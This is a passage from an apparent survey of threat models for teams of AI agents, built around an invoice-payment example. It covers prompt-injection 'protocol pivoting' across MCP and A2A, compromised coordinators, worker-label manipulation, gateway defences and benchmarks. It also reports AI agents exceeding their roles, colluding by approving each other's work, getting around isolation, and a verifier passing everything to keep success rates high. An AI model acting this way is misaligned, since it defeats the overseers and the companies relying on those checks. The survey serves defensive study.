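
Lotfi and colleagues propose fixing the lost identities with a signed token that records who started a task and who has passed it on, much as the hash-linked record by Laws and colleagues does for a whole job. They also want each conversation to have an owner, and they want independent parties to certify skills. They reported the conversation and identity problems to the protocol's maintainers, who are working with them on changes. Certification doesn't cover how an agent behaves while running, as Lotfi and colleagues accept, so an account checker can still be compromised the day after it is certified.

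*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) compared A2A with three other standards and found that all four still have security and integrity risks. The Agent Network Protocol, one of the four, secures agents' identities with cryptography, but an agent's credentials can remain valid after an update changes the agent.

### MCP and instructions from a trusted agent

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. An agent sends its requests for a tool to a program called an MCP server, which carries them out. Authentication was optional in the protocol's early versions, and Techzine's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP* reports a scan that found 1,862 servers on the internet that did not require it. Anyone who found one of these servers had the same access as the agent it was meant for.

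In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri of the security company Akamai described a major revision of MCP before its scheduled release on July 28, 2026. They expected it to remove weak authentication methods and prevent session hijacking at the protocol level. But the revision also leaves developers to keep track of each session, which gives them new opportunities to make mistakes.

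Better authentication doesn't help when the agent making the request has been manipulated. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, calls one version of this problem "protocol pivoting". His own account is in a draft submitted to the internet's standards body, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026). The attack has four steps:

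1. An attacker plants an instruction in something an agent reads.
2. The agent follows it and uses an MCP tool to reach an internal service.
3. The agent delegates a task to a second agent over A2A, and the second agent inherits the trust placed in the first.
4. The second agent deals with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

Every request in an attack of this kind can come from a genuine agent with valid credentials. *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), an earlier paper on such attacks, attributes the problem to designers' assumption that each protocol would operate alone.

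In October 2026, Infobae, a Spanish-language news site, described malicious instructions passing from one trusting agent to the next inside organisations such as JPMorgan Chase. The flaws that Mohiuddin reported were narrower. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that MCP servers contacted web addresses supplied by agents without checking where they led. Someone who could steer an agent could therefore make the server contact internal systems.

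Google rated its flaw 8.0 out of 10 for severity. At JPMorgan, one of two tools checked addresses against an approved list, but the other fetched any address it was given. The software company Weaviate, a French government directorate and an Indonesian city also fixed flaws of this type.

These cases are good evidence for the second step of protocol pivoting, but they don't show that anyone carried an attack through the third and fourth steps, from one organisation's agent to another. Syed's draft presents movement between protocols as an area for further analysis, and the scanner it describes had worked only on test systems built to contain the flaws.

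Mohiuddin had predicted in May that teams with no shared code or owner would make the same mistake. One person found the five fixes by looking for them, so we can't use them to estimate how common the mistake is. But they show another way compromises can be related, since agents with different models and operators may still depend on tools with the same flaw.

The draft mainly recommends that MCP servers treat everything in an agent's request as untrusted, even when they have verified the agent's identity. A server should check where an address leads at the moment it connects, because an attacker can redirect a domain name after an earlier check. It should also run on a machine that can reach only the systems it needs. The invoice team's payment tool already follows a similar principle, so it refuses a compromised payer's request to pay the thief's account even though the request is authentic.

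## What changes when the central coordinator is compromised

The payment tool protects against a compromised payer, but it carries out the coordinator's instructions. An attacker who compromises the coordinator can therefore make the tool pay any account.

### Why analyses trust the coordinator

Many threat models leave out the case of a compromised coordinator. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) describes a prototype in which agents manage network routers, and assumes that no attacker controls the coordinator. *MAGIQ* (2026), which gives a formal security model for teams of agents, allows a corrupted coordinator but does not guarantee that the team will then do the task correctly. The attacker may replace the task, the requests to other agents and the final result.

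The coordinator needs to see the whole task to divide it up, and it needs the authority to start every worker and act on their answers. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) explains that keeping knowledge of the whole task from the workers limits the damage a compromised worker can do. But the coordinator then holds everything the workers lack, so there may be little an analysis can guarantee if it assumes the attacker controls the coordinator.

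### One coordinator in place of several colluders

A thief who would otherwise have to compromise both the matcher and the account checker needs to compromise only the coordinator. A compromised coordinator can skip every check and release the payment, which the honest payer then sends. It can also release the same payment twice.

Suppose, for illustration, that the coordinator, the matcher and the account checker each have a 5% chance of being compromised in a year, independently, and that the two workers always collude if both are compromised. The chance that the thief can get a forged invoice paid is about 5.24%. Ruling out collusion reduces it only to 5%. Protecting the coordinator instead reduces it to 0.25%. Whether the workers collude matters much only if the coordinator is protected.

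### Harm by position

*Train Locally, Learn Together* gives some evidence of how much a central position matters. Besides the chain described earlier, it tested a team in which three Analyzers worked separately on the same request and a Synthesizer compared their analyses and wrote the answer. As before, a compromised agent ran on an unaligned copy of the model. The table shows how often the team gave harmful answers.

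| Compromised agent | Attack success rate | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | – |
| Analyzer 1 | 27.0% | 7.5 |
| Analyzer 2 | 22.6% | 3.1 |
| Analyzer 3 | 25.8% | 6.3 |
| Synthesizer | 52.8% | 33.3 |
| All four | 73.0% | 53.5 |

Compromising the Synthesizer alone added almost twice as much as the separate increases from compromising each of the three Analyzers combined. Adding honest Analyzers didn't reduce the Synthesizer's influence. In teams of three to eight agents, compromising it always added at least 22 points, and it added 28 in the team of eight.

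Issuing the final answer isn't enough to explain the effect of compromising the coordinator. In the chain, the Decider issued the final answer, yet compromising it raised the rate only from 17.6% to 18.9%. The Solver, which wrote the first draft, was the influential agent there. A company should therefore test which position matters most in its own team of agents, since the names of the roles may mislead.

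Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences between Analyzers mean little. The experiment also had no run with all three Analyzers compromised and an honest Synthesizer, which would have been the fairest comparison between one central agent and several colluders. The Synthesizer only combined answers, and a coordinator that also assigns work and holds permissions could presumably do more harm.

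### Steering an honest coordinator

An attacker can sometimes get the same result without compromising the coordinator. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* gives the example of a compliance agent whose tool returns an instruction to approve all requests. The agent sends the coordinator a tainted approval, and the coordinator passes it on without checking it again.

The six agents in that study were a coordinator and five workers for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. Of the 14 attacks, three manipulated the coordinator, four used messages between agents, four used tool results and three used the user's input. Even with safety rules in the agents' standing instructions, attacks could make 67% of them exceed their role in at least one way. Attacks through tool results succeeded 43% of the time.

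Each of the four defences addressed a different kind of attack. Signing messages and recording their origin cut attacks between agents by 91%, and cleaning text from other agents and from tools cut attacks through tool results by 78%. Giving each role only the tools it needed removed every route to extra privileges. Monitoring for unusual messages caught 84% of attempts to attack through the coordinator. These percentages are for a fixed list of attacks, and an attacker who knew the defences would look for others.

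*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied a subtler influence, the label on a worker. The coordinator couldn't change any files itself and had to choose among four workers. Labels could show which model a worker ran on, how powerful that model was, or whether it came from the same family as the coordinator's model. One worker had a harmful goal and the other three served the user. The attacker could alter one worker's context or label, but not the coordinator, the permissions or the tools.

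In one run, a user asked for more disk space, and the installed cleaning tool was written to delete every cache directory. Swapped labels made an outside worker appear to belong to the coordinator's model family. The coordinator let that worker run the tool, while the worker that actually belonged to that family only inspected the script. Another worker checked the action after the deletion, and the task still ended as a success.

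Across the eight coordinators in the main comparison, reversing the family labels raised the share of tasks in which the coordinator obtained the harmful worker's response, from 25.9% to 74.6%. The share in which that response determined what the team did rose much less, from 18.1% to 25.3%. In Mao and colleagues' examples, the mix of models changed along with the label, so the label may not account for the whole increase.

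Consulting more workers provided limited protection. With all four consulted, a safer response was available in 84.0% of the tasks where some worker recommended a dangerous action, but it determined the outcome in only 25.0%. When another worker contradicted the harmful response, the coordinator still acted on it 72.0% of the time, averaged over 16 combinations of coordinator and surrounding software. But contradictions were uncommon, and the coordinator still followed the harmful worker after one in only 760 of 27,826 valid runs.

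When all four workers had replied and one contradicted another, the risk spread much less often if the coordinator changed course before the first action (13.4% of tasks) than if it did so afterwards (56.5%).

Mao and colleagues tested defences on one coordinator model, Minimax-M3, under three kinds of agent software. Proving that the labels were genuine raised the final harm score under all three, in one case from 17.6 to 24.1, probably because it made the labels more persuasive. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements but reduced the final harm score under only one of the three. The invoice team already has some protection, because its roles are fixed and a label can't change which worker checks the bank account.

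### Moving trust to a smaller component

Some designs treat the coordinator as untrusted and require every action to pass through trusted, ordinary software. In *AID-Guard* (2026), the attacker may control the planner and all the other agents. In *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), agents can only propose changes to a company's systems, and a separate broker holds the credentials to carry them out.

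These designs still contain parts that must not fail. In *AID-Guard*, someone who steals a confirmation key can fake the user's presence but can't forge the underlying authorisation. Someone who controls the gateway defeats the main guarantee. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* can't detect false evidence signed by a compromised source. The advantage of these designs is that hidden text in a delivery note can't manipulate software that compares a request with a list of permissions.

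*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) develops such a design for chains of delegation. The attacker may fully compromise one member of the chain, possibly the coordinator, for the length of a session. The trusted parts are the identity provider, the software that decides on requests, the gateway that enforces those decisions, the signed policy, the approval service and the log.

1. When a user starts a session, the system signs a record of what the session may do. The record lists the permitted resources, types of action and classes of data, along with combinations of actions that are forbidden. It also sets budgets and states the purpose of the task.
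2. When one agent delegates to another, the system gives the second agent only the permissions that both the first agent and the second agent's role have. Forbidden combinations carry over, and nobody further down the chain can remove them.
3. Every tool call goes to the gateway, which checks the agent's identity, its permissions and remaining budget, whether the request belongs to this task, and whether it fits the stated purpose. High-impact actions also need an approval tied to the exact details of the request.
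4. The system logs each action before carrying it out, and refuses the action if the log is unavailable.

### The containment theorem

Each resource has a score between 0 and 1 for how much damage its misuse could do. Muruaga's examples are 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared document, 0.72 for a customer's personal record, 0.78 for sending an external email and 0.88 for a production database. Each agent has a ceiling, and using a resource deducts that resource's score from what remains. An agent can access a resource only if it has permission and the score is no greater than the remainder.

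The theorem is that an agent's reach never exceeds that of the agent that delegated to it. Permissions can only shrink with each delegation, ceilings can't rise, and whatever the agents above an agent have already used counts against it. The coordinator can therefore reach anything a worker can.

Suppose the coordinator's ceiling is 0.90, each delegation multiplies the ceiling by Muruaga's default of 0.7, and every agent has permission for all five resources. The last column shows what happens if the coordinator edits a shared document before delegating.

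| Agent | Ceiling | Reach at the start | Reach after 0.40 is spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 0.90 | All five resources | Calendar entry, shared document |
| Worker | 0.63 | Calendar entry, shared document | Calendar entry |
| Worker's helper | 0.44 | Calendar entry, shared document | Nothing |

The bound is useful for a compromised worker, which can't touch the customer's record or the database, but very loose for a compromised coordinator, which starts with all five resources. The theorem bounds each agent by the one above it, so for the coordinator it guarantees only that the damage won't exceed what the user handed over. It also doesn't require the reach to shrink further down the chain. Muruaga acknowledges that a company could give every agent the same permissions and ceiling and still satisfy the theorem.

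Bans on combinations of actions do more to limit a compromised coordinator. A session might allow an agent to read confidential documents or send external email, but not both. Muruaga proves that if every forbidden outcome requires some pair of actions, and the policy bans at least one required pair for each outcome, no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome. The gateway must also check requests one at a time, so that two agents can't each complete half of a pair at the same moment.

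The proof holds only if the list of pairs is complete. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools, the full policy blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% of them got through when one pair was missing.

### The test on 609 pairs

Muruaga also tested the gateway on AgentDojo, a benchmark with office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. Each of the 609 tests paired an ordinary task with an attack and inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had no chance to refuse the inserted call, so the tests measured only the gateway.

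| Attack | Without the gateway | With the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft, across the four kinds of task | 75–100% | 0% |
| Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used a type of action that the user's task also needed, such as creating a calendar event. The other four could delete files because the policy hadn't banned reading and deleting in the same session.

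In separate runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the protection lowered the agent's task completion rate by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody did. The checks took well under a millisecond.

This is strong evidence that a gateway can stop data theft by an agent that has turned completely hostile. But AgentDojo tests one agent with tools, not a coordinator with a team. Muruaga tested delegation separately in 99 constructed scenarios, with chains of two to eight steps, and all of them matched the model's predictions. Nobody has yet tested this gateway with a hostile coordinator in charge of working agents. The attacker in the 609 pairs also acted only once, at a fixed moment, while a real attacker could spread out its actions and learn from each refusal.

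### What still gets through

The gateway tracks forbidden combinations only within a session, so an agent can read a confidential document in one session and send it out in the next. Muruaga's own test of this attack succeeded. The threat model excludes attackers who operate across sessions, but a coordinator that handles invoices all day and keeps a memory between sessions could easily be one. Opening a new session for each invoice would make the problem worse.

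Misuse within the permitted scope is the more serious gap for the invoice team. The gateway mostly checks the type of action and the resource involved, not whether the details are right. In InjecAgent, 60.4% of direct-harm attacks still worked under the full policy because each needed only one permitted action. Paying an invoice is also a single permitted action for the coordinator, and a payment to the thief differs from a genuine one only in the account number.

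Requiring a person to approve the exact account and amount would help, because the coordinator couldn't change them afterwards. The coordinator could still mislead that person.

Muruaga argues that both theorems still hold when several agents in the chain are compromised. The gateway keeps one history for the whole session, so two workers can't split a forbidden pair between them. The guarantee therefore holds without the non-collusion assumption, but it covers only actions. If a matcher and an account checker both report a false "pass", they have done nothing the gateway would refuse.

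The invoice team can close part of this gap by changing its payment tool to pay only when it has signed passes from the matcher, the account checker and the approver, each naming the same invoice, amount and account. The workers would also need to fetch the purchase order and the supplier's details themselves, because a compromised coordinator could show them forgeries. The coordinator could then still delay a payment, but it could not invent one. In the earlier illustration, the chance of theft would fall from 5.24% to 0.25%, and the remaining risk would come entirely from collusion between the matcher and the account checker. The company would then rely on the payment tool and the workers' keys instead of a language model.

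### A mediator that prevents collusion

Cryptographers have studied using a central party to stop the others from colluding. In *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model*, Alwen, Katz and colleagues describe an Israeli health fund that auctioned a contract among insurance companies. The bidders sat in separate rooms without phones, and an auctioneer went from room to room collecting bids. A computer that carried all the messages could do the auctioneer's job.

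Separate rooms aren't enough if bidders can hide signals in their bids, so the mediator has to remove the signals. It starts from an ordinary protocol for computing a joint result and changes how each message travels:

1. The sender and the mediator jointly compute the next message and the sender's signature on it. Only the mediator sees the result.
2. The mediator sends every other party a commitment to the message, which works like a sealed envelope. The recipient can't read the contents, and the mediator can't change them later.
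3. At the end, the mediator and each party jointly compute that party's answer, and only that party learns it.

The parties never see one another's messages, so they cannot use them to pass hidden signals. A party could still signal by choosing when to drop out. To limit this, the mediator keeps sending envelopes with dummy contents. The others learn only at the end that somebody dropped out, not who or when, so at most one bit gets through.

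If the mediator is corrupt, the colluders can use it to talk freely, and it can stop the computation before the honest parties get their answers. But the honest parties' inputs remain private, and any answers they receive are correct. The mediator can't alter an honest party's message without forging a signature, and it has to prove that it sent everyone the same thing. The parties need a reliable way to recognise one another's keys, because otherwise a corrupt mediator could split them into groups that each unknowingly run a separate computation.

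This failure is much less severe than the one in *MAGIQ*, where a corrupt coordinator leaves no assurance that the task is done properly. Alwen and colleagues' mediator passes messages but can't decide the result, whereas the invoice coordinator decides who gets paid. Requiring signed passes at the payment tool would make the invoice coordinator more like the mediator. It wouldn't remove hidden signals, though, because Alwen and colleagues' method for doing that requires a precisely specified computation, and agents write free text.

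Ciampi and colleagues replaced the mediator with a shared broadcast channel and trusted hardware devices. If an attacker compromises the devices, the protocol keeps its ordinary security but no longer prevents collusion. The same happens when a party quits early, although the others can then identify a culprit. Ciampi and colleagues therefore have the parties put down deposits, so that a party loses more by quitting than it gains.

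### Doing without a coordinator

A team can also do without a central agent. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) compared a star, in which one central agent talks to all the others, with a fully connected team. It used a model of how people form opinions. Each agent's view is a mixture of its original belief, its current belief and what its neighbours think, while the attacker's view never changes.

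In the model, an attacker at the centre of a star of N agents contributes 1/N + ψ(N − 1)/N of the team's average final opinion, where ψ is the weight that an honest agent ends up giving to its neighbours rather than to its own original belief. The attacker's own opinion accounts for 1/N, and the rest comes from the other N − 1 agents, who each end up a fraction ψ of the way towards that opinion. How much they trust the attacker compared with other agents makes no difference, because they hear from nobody else.

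The table uses six agents, with ψ set to 0.5 for illustration and equal attention to every neighbour. The last column gives the attack success that Abedini and colleagues measured with real language models in teams of six.

| Attacker's position | Share of final opinion in the model | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Anywhere in a fully connected team | 0.31 | 0.33 |
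| Edge of a star | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The arrangements rank in the same order in both columns, although the columns measure different things, and Abedini and colleagues prove that the model always gives this order with three or more agents. The star is the best arrangement when a worker is compromised and the worst when the centre is. If all six agents are equally likely to be compromised, the measured results average 0.31 for the star, almost the same as for the fully connected team. The star does better as long as fewer than about 22% of compromises hit the centre. A coordinator is therefore a good choice for a company that can protect it better than the workers, but a bad one if attackers can pick their target.

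When the team grows to 100 agents with the same settings, an attacker at the centre of a star still has a share of about 0.5, while one in a fully connected team has only 0.02. The star result fits the Synthesizer results, in which extra honest agents gave no protection.

These attackers could only argue and held no special permissions, so the figures probably understate what a compromised coordinator that can release payments could do. The comparison also involved agents discussing a shared question, whereas the invoice workers do different jobs, and something still has to decide when their checks justify a payment.

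A malicious agent can still take the coordinator's role in a team designed without one, as happened in the tests by Laws and colleagues. Their defence also brings back a central point of trust, the auditor.

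## What a safety analysis can claim after excluding threats

Every defence described so far trusts some component, such as an auditor, a gateway or a payment tool, and most of the analyses also leave out some attacks. Five threat models published in 2026 show how much these exclusions vary. Three of them, by Laws and colleagues, Muruaga and Brito and Baquero, cover teams, while the other two cover a single agent that reads hostile text. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) measures how often such text makes an agent reveal a secret or choose a forbidden action. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that learns which tool calls are normal for an agent and blocks the rest.

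In the table, "in" means that the analysis allows for the threat, and "out" means that it doesn't.

| Threat model | Collusion | Compromised coordinator | Altered model | Network tampering | Attack across sessions | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and colleagues | Out | No coordinator | Out | Out | Not stated | None |
| Muruaga | In, but not tested | In | In | Not stated | Out | For some exclusions |
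| Brito and Baquero | Malicious majorities out | Out | Not stated | In | Not stated | Needs separate evidence |
| Alpay and Alpay | One agent | One agent | Out | Not stated | Not stated | Covers the application only |
| Sequeira and colleagues | One agent | One agent | Out | Out | Not stated | For some exclusions |

Only Muruaga mentions attacks that continue from one session to the next. Readers of the other four have to guess whether such attacks were ruled out or overlooked, and either would limit the results just as much.

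### Three reasons for leaving a threat out

Analysts leave out a threat because they judge it unlikely, another safeguard handles it, or it is too hard to analyse. With the right evidence, a company can use either of the first two reasons to support a claim about its own system. Difficulty is a good reason to limit the scope of a research project, but it doesn't make an attack less likely.

None of the five threat models includes an argument that an excluded attack is unlikely. Kamara and colleagues did argue that collusion is unlikely, and the invoice company could use their argument for a supplier and an employee of the outside firm who have never met. The company would need evidence about who can reach each worker, what they would gain, and whether one person could reach two workers. The argument doesn't cover a single thief who plants text for both the matcher and the account checker.

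Muruaga leaves several excluded threats to other safeguards. The gateway doesn't check the details of a request, such as the account number, so each bank or database has to keep its own access checks. The monitor that Sequeira and colleagues built could fill part of this gap, because it compares sensitive values with a list of known ones and checks whether they came from a trusted source. But they assume that nobody alters retrieved content on its way to the agent, and their monitor relies partly on the agent's own account of where each value came from. A company that combines the two defences therefore still needs secure connections and some independent record of the values. For every threat that any of these safeguards excludes, the company needs another safeguard that it has tested, or it has to accept the risk.

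Safeguards can also create new failures. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt give the example of a filter that cleans up a query between agents and drops some of its context, so the database returns the wrong data. The claim that another safeguard handles a threat should therefore be tested on the whole system, with that safeguard switched on.

The remaining exclusions mostly reflect the limits of a method. Muruaga's gateway would need a lasting record of earlier sessions to stop an attack spread over several sessions. Sequeira and colleagues leave out attacks that change only what an agent writes, because these produce no tool call for the monitor to block. This exclusion is reasonable for an email assistant whose worst actions are tool calls. In the invoice team, though, the attack the company most needs to stop is a false "pass" from the matcher, which is only text.

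### Four kinds of claim

Suppose the company has rebuilt its payment tool to require three signed passes, as described earlier, and has added a daily cap on payments made without human approval. For each kind of claim, the table gives one wording that evidence could support and one that goes too far.

| Kind of claim | Supportable | Overstated |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional guarantee | If the payment tool works and nobody has stolen a worker's key, no payment leaves without signed passes from the matcher, the account checker and the approver. | The team cannot pay a forged invoice. |
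| Measured attack success rate | Testers who could compromise one worker submitted 200 forged invoices, and the team paid four. | The team stops 98% of fraud. |
| Detection and attribution | In test runs with exactly one compromised worker, an auditor instructed to name one was right 98% of the time. | The auditor finds 98% of compromised workers. |
| Limit on damage | While the payment tool works, at most $50,000 a day can leave without a person's approval, however many agents are compromised. | An attack can cost the company at most $50,000. |

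A conditional guarantee needs both a proof and evidence that its conditions hold in the system as the company runs it. Muruaga's proof about forbidden combinations of actions also assumes that the list of combinations stays the same throughout a session. Muruaga scores the list's completeness as the share of forbidden outcomes it covers. The policy for office tasks scored 100%, but the score counts only outcomes that somebody thought to forbid.

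A guarantee can also fail because a tool is mislabeled. On Agent Security Bench, a set of simulated attacks, the gateway let through 60 of 200 stealthy attacks even though its policy banned reading data and then sending it outside. The software that sorted tools into types had classed two data-exporting tools as tools that only write data. The theorem was still true, but it didn't apply to mislabeled tools.

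A report of an attack success rate should state which attacks were tried, what the attacker knew, and how many trials there were. If the team pays four of 200 forged invoices, the measured rate is 2%, but the true rate for such attacks could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5% because of chance alone. The rate also applies only to a single attempt. If each forged invoice independently has a 2% chance of being paid, a thief who sends 50 has a 64% chance of getting at least one paid.

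Alpay and Alpay point out that a successful attack proves a system insecure, but a failed one doesn't prove it secure. Their tests hide a unique string in the text an agent reads and look for that string in the reply, so an agent that paraphrased a secret would pass. Reid and colleagues describe a similar imbalance in cases where another organisation's agent has a reason to hide its abilities. One example shows that the agent has an ability, but no practical number of tests can show that it lacks one.

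A low rate is more likely to carry over to a new model if the defence removes the hostile text before the model reads it than if it only adds a warning. A warning works only if the model follows it, so the company would have to retest it whenever it changed models. Alpay and Alpay record which of these methods each defence uses.

Detection results often omit the number of false alarms. Suppose an auditor catches 98% of attacks, wrongly accuses somebody in 2% of clean invoices, and one invoice in 1,000 is part of an attack. Over 100,000 invoices, it would raise 98 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones, so only about one alarm in 21 would be real. Laws and colleagues' study can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate, because every record their auditor examined contained an attacker. The auditor must also identify the right worker, since blaming the wrong one leaves the compromised worker in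 place.

A limit on damage needs the fewest assumptions about attackers. The daily cap holds even if the workers collude or the coordinator is compromised, provided that the payment tool enforces it and no other route to the bank exists. But the company also has to know how long an attack could go unnoticed, because ten days at $50,000 a day is $500,000. Muruaga's budgets reset each session, so they limit a day's damage only if something also limits the number of sessions. A cap on payments also does not stop a worker from leaking suppliers' bank details.

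### Carrying an exclusion into a number

Suppose a defence stops 98% of the attacks within its scope, and 5% of the attacks the company will face fall outside that scope. If the defence stops none of the excluded attacks, it stops 0.95 × 98% = 93.1% of all attacks. If it stops all of them, the total is 93.1% + 5% = 98.1%. The overall rate is therefore known only to within a range, which is always as wide as the excluded share.

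The top of the range is optimistic, because it requires the defence to do better against untested attacks than against the ones it was built for. At the bottom of the range, 6.9% of attacks would get through, more than three times the 2% suggested by a success rate of 98%.

Alpay and Alpay use the same arithmetic but split runs by whether the hostile text reaches the model or the defence removes it first. They then weight the attack success rate in each group by that group's share of the runs. They can measure both rates, whereas the success rate of out-of-scope attacks is unknown.

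The calculation also treats all attacks as equally harmful. Suppose a successful attack costs $2,000 if it is in scope and $40,000 if it isn't. Out of 1,000 attacks, the 19 in-scope attacks that succeed would cost $38,000, while the 50 out-of-scope attacks could cost $2 million. Most of the company's possible losses would then come from attacks that the defence's 98% doesn't cover.

The 5% is usually somebody's judgement. Reid and colleagues report that data on real failures of agents is scarce. Public databases record only harms that have become public, and companies worried about their reputations tend not to publish the failures they discover internally. The problem is worse for collusion, because the company may never notice a successful case.

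Some evidence could still inform the estimate. The company's records of past invoice fraud may show how often two people took part. It could hire testers to attack in any way they like and count how many choose an attack outside the scope. It could also take attacks that work on one worker and try them on the others, to see how easily one thief could control two. If the exclusion depends on keeping agents apart, the company should look for ways around the separation, since the agents in OpenAI's July 2026 test found one.

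Attackers can also change the share of attacks that are excluded. Once a defence blocks the in-scope attacks, attackers have a reason to switch to excluded ones, so a figure from before the defence was in place is probably too low. An attacker who knows the exclusions might use only excluded attacks, and the defence might not stop any of them.

Working backwards from the decision often helps. If the company wants to stop at least 95% of attacks even in the worst case, excluded attacks can make up no more than about 3% of the total. People who can't agree on the exact share may still agree on whether it is above 3%.

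### Why safe members do not make a safe team

Analysts can also exclude a threat by testing agents one at a time, which leaves out their interactions. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent mentioned a contact list that didn't exist and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that the list had existed and become corrupted, and they all started trying to recover it, even though people repeatedly told them it had never existed. The empty file was harmless in itself, and a test of the agent that made it would probably have found nothing alarming.

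The same can happen when every agent does its job correctly. Suppose the invoice company requires a manager's approval above $10,000, and a supplier splits a $40,000 bill into five invoices of $8,000. Each invoice matches a purchase order, names a known account and is within the limit. Every worker is right to pass every invoice, but no worker adds them up, so the team pays $40,000 without a manager seeing it. The approval rule applies to the team's combined payments, so testing each worker separately can't show whether the team follows it.

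Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole team in the arrangement the company will use. Testers start with a few agents and a limited set of actions, then add more as they gain confidence. They also cause faults on purpose, such as by making a worker unavailable, corrupting an intermediate result or having two tools contradict each other, and watch whether the team contains the fault, makes it worse or recovers. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt suggest planting false or harmful content in some agents and measuring how far it spreads under different team layouts.

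Such tests require many runs. The number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of agents, and testers have to repeat each one because the same starting point can lead to different results. Researchers therefore tend to use simplified simulations, but Reid and colleagues warn of a wide gap between what these cover and what happens in use. A team-level test is still much better evidence about the team than five separate certificates for its members.

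### Recording what a claim depends on

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power and rail have long used safety cases. The argument starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. It also lists its assumptions, so that a reader who doubts one can see which claims depend on it. If the system changes often, the author should record what observation would invalidate each assumption.

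For the invoice team, part of the record might look like this.

| Assumption | Evidence | Observation that would void it |
|---|---|---|
| The matcher and the account checker have different base models | A written statement from the outside firm | The firm switches to the matcher's base model |
| No attacker controls both of them | Separate operators and separate sources of documents | The same hidden text turns up in a delivery note and on a supplier's website |
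| The payment tool requires three signed passes | Tests with missing, altered and repeated passes | The log shows a payment without them |
| Workers carry nothing over from one invoice to the next | The company has switched off their memory | A worker's report mentions an earlier invoice |

The last column is useful only if someone looks for these events and knows what to do if one occurs. If the same hidden text turns up in both places, the company can no longer rely on any figure that assumes non-collusion. It might have a person check every payment until it has repeated the analysis without that assumption.

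Muruaga presents the gateway's theorems in a partly similar form, with the assumptions, guarantee and supporting tests side by side. A company adopting the gateway would need to add its own warning signs, such as a new tool that nobody has classified.

Test results also go out of date. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of other agents, then six months later competes with dozens. They suggest updating the tests regularly and comparing the agent's current behaviour with its past behaviour, which can reveal a change in the agent even when its surroundings have changed too. A safety case should therefore give each test result an expiry date.

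A safety case can list only the assumptions its authors notice. It would help to have a reviewer who had no part in building the system look for missing ones.

### Guidance from OWASP and the Australian government

In April 2025, OWASP published a guide that applies an existing list of threats from AI agents to teams of them. The guide uses MAESTRO, a method in which analysts examine the weaknesses in each layer of an agent's design and how the layers interact, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*. A reference manual based on the guide, also called *MAESTRO*, presents it as an addition to OWASP's list of threats, not a replacement. In December, OWASP (2025) published the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which includes forged messages between agents and false signals that spread through automated systems.

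Lists like these remind analysts of threats they might have missed, but anyone who works only from a list excludes whatever isn't on it. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt compared the guide with 17 threats they thought it should cover, and found ten missing and seven only partly covered. Some of the 17 are ordinary errors, such as a task that changes slightly each time one agent passes it to another. Others affect the assumption that agents don't collude. For example, the guide only partly covers agents that learn to approve each other's work, such as a verifier that accepts everything an executor produces because this keeps the team's success rate high. An analyst who followed the guide closely could therefore exclude some forms of collusion unintentionally.

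The August 2026 report by Reid and colleagues for the Australian government's industry department starts with who governs the agents. One organisation may control them all, several organisations may share a set of rules, or there may be no common authority. The invoice team fits the second case because an outside firm runs the account checker. The company can't inspect or change that agent as it can the other four, so it depends on what the contract lets it see and demand.

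Analysts then trace how conditions such as a shared model could lead to a failure, and how the failure could cause harm. They choose controls that prevent the failure or limit the harm, and separately check that those controls work. For example, the company could add known forgeries to the payments that reviewers approve, and count how many the reviewers catch. Reid and colleagues don't prescribe particular controls, because a company with little at stake may reasonably accept more failures.

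Their framework excludes some threats too. It treats single-agent failures as background and directs readers to four other guides, which clearly leaves those threats to other safeguards. It also leaves out cases where a person breaks the agreed rules. These seem to include the corrupt employee who rewrites the account checker, so the invoice company would have to cover that threat some other way.

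OWASP's lists are more useful for finding threats, and the Australian framework is more useful for working out who could address them. A company that used both would still have to write down why it excluded each threat and estimate how much the excluded threats matter.

### Narrow scopes and forgotten exclusions

Excluding some threats is unavoidable, as Rescorla and Korver observed, and it also makes a result easier to check and to combine with others. Brito and Baquero's integrity check, for example, has a clear boundary, so a company knows that it needs a different defence against specialists that lie. An analysis that tried to cover every attacker would take much longer and probably reach vaguer conclusions.

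A narrow scope is most convincing when the company narrows the system's range of behaviour as well as the analysis. Sequeira and colleagues argue that an agent built for one job needs only a small part of what its tools allow, and that a smaller range of behaviour is easier to check. An email agent rarely has a good reason to forward a message and then delete it, so a monitor can treat that sequence as suspicious. Limiting the invoice workers' reports to "pass" or "fail" also narrows the range of behaviour to check.

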